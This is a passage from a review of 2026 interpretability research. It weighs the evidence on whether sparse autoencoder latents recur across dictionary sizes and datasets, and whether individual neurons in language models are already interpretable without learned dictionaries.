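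To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Two collections split the datasets by whether they were built from Wikipedia, two split them at random, and the fifth was the full mixture. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, of principal components. Latents that were common in both collections were again much more likely to match.

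Principal component analysis is easy to beat because its directions must be perpendicular and the whole set shifts with the data. A better baseline is the agreement between dictionaries trained on identical data with different random seeds. That agreement fell from 87% at 4,096 latents to 54% at 32,768, so some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained on different text collections probably has nothing to do with the text.

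The researchers also compared the two embedding models with each other. Of the 131,072 latents in each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000, or 8%, had a counterpart with closely matching activity in the other model. Lowering the required correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 raised this to about 27,000. The shared latents covered subjects as specific as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These results are evidence that different networks share some features, but they are far from showing that all networks use the same set.

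### Broad latents that disappear and return

The third prediction is the most surprising, because splitting and absorption often remove general latents from larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues measured how well the best single latent detected categories at different levels: the first one or two letters of a word, the country or continent of a city, and biological groups from kingdom to genus. At every level, the average F1 was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

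As the dictionaries grew, the general latent for some letters disappeared and then came back. The Gemini dictionary of 512 latents had a latent for words starting with A, which was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the closest latent was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24–39% of the words in the other three groups, which had their own latents. In the dictionary of 131,072, a general latent was active on at least 93% of the words in every group, and each group also had its own latent.

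Peng and colleagues explain this with a parent feature, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". With one latent for all three, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. With two, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, "pet", "cat" and "dog" can each have their own latent. They call the combined directions molecules, and predict that these break up into their parts as a dictionary grows.

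However, L0 had increased along with dictionary size, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest two. When the researchers also set L0 to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. The return of the general latent is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size. The researchers say splitting may result mainly from an L0 that is too low, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that many public dictionaries allow too few active latents. The result still shows that a large dictionary can have good latents for both a parent feature and its children.

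Among latents for prefixes starting with A, the median similarity between decoder directions fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the dictionary grew from 32,768 latents to 131,072. This is another sign that molecules break up, but it calls for the same caution because L0 also doubled between the two runs.

Peng and colleagues also broke individual latents into components. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They expressed its direction as a weighted sum of 17 directions from the largest dictionary, and the main ones belonged to separate latents for these meanings. Leask and colleagues had done nearly the opposite on GPT-2, rebuilding a large dictionary's directions from those of a small one. If each dictionary's directions are roughly sums of the other's, the fit alone can't establish which are basic.

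### What persistence does not establish

The tests count how many latents recur, but the theory gives no minimum for that count because C and α are unknown. In the example with α = 2 and C = 1, it guaranteed 64 latents out of 4,096, or under 2%. The observed 70% is far higher, so the result supports convergence in general but is only weak evidence for this theorem. The observed rate is also lower than the 94–96% in the simulations where the postulate was true, even though the simulations used a stricter cut-off. The simulations are much simpler than real embeddings, so the gap alone doesn't refute the postulate.

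Two latents can match at a threshold of 0.7 and still differ substantially. For example, a clean latent for one feature can match an equal mixture of that feature and another. At a similarity of exactly 0.7, two latents share 49% of their squared length. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that counts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner. Between 25% and 57% of latents still matched across training collections, so ambiguous pairings are not the main problem. But the rule doesn't test whether either latent's direction represents a single feature.

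Latents can also recur because of regularities in the text. The largest Gemini dictionary has a latent for the standard sentence about daily values on food labels, which any method for finding common patterns would probably detect. Heap and colleagues' dictionaries for random networks had many latents for single words, and such latents might also persist across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues compared their dictionaries with principal components and clusters, but an untrained embedding model would have been a more informative control.

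Unlike the language models in most of this research, an embedding model produces a summary of an entire text as its final output. No later layer reads this embedding, so researchers can't check whether later computation uses a latent separately. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of a language model. The dense and continuous structure that other researchers have found there would be a harder case. Peng's group argues that a curved arrangement can arise from ordinary features that tend to occur together, and found, for instance, that a few latents were enough to reproduce such shapes for dates and colours. This fits their postulate, but it also fits an account in which the curve itself is the feature.

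### Reading neurons instead

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes that researchers need to learn a dictionary, which any debate over the right one assumes. It argues that most neurons have a recognisable role, and that the field turned to learned dictionaries because it misread a few early examples.

One of these examples came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now argues that no later part of the network reads the combination, which some part would have to do if the network were storing the car feature there. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the improved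 network didn't combine unrelated things either, but had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car.

Cammarata considers the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The audit is preliminary, and the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron that originally detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", so a rater who saw only the final examples might call it polysemantic.

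*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellows programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

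*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements from Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random alternatives make the task easier, as they did in Leask and colleagues' test of meta-latents.

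A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This result applies to strong activations, which account for most of the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

How sparse neurons are depends on the model and on how one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from a pseudonymous account on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 38% to 21.5%. The Goodfire test had also left one group of neurons, the shared expert, untouched. With that group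 included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

These totals cover all layers, so they can't be compared directly with the L0 of a dictionary for one layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons directly with sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that the neurons are as sparse a basis. They used this result to trace circuits through neurons without training a dictionary.

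If this holds up, it removes one of the main reasons for training dictionaries on MLP layers. Unlike a dictionary's latents, a layer's neurons don't depend on the interpreter's choice of seed, dictionary size or L0, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers who train a dictionary on an MLP layer should at least show that its latents explain more than the layer's neurons do. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023, but their one-layer model may be a poor guide to current models.

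The evidence is less clear for practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoder latents also usually do worse than supervised probes.

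Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition, because combinations of neurons may still represent far more concepts than there are neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A rare concept could therefore be spread over many neurons that make sense individually. A large dictionary might give such a concept its own latent, making it easier to find. In the residual stream, where no axis is special, researchers can read the vectors that neurons add, but those vectors leave out what the token embeddings and attention contribute.
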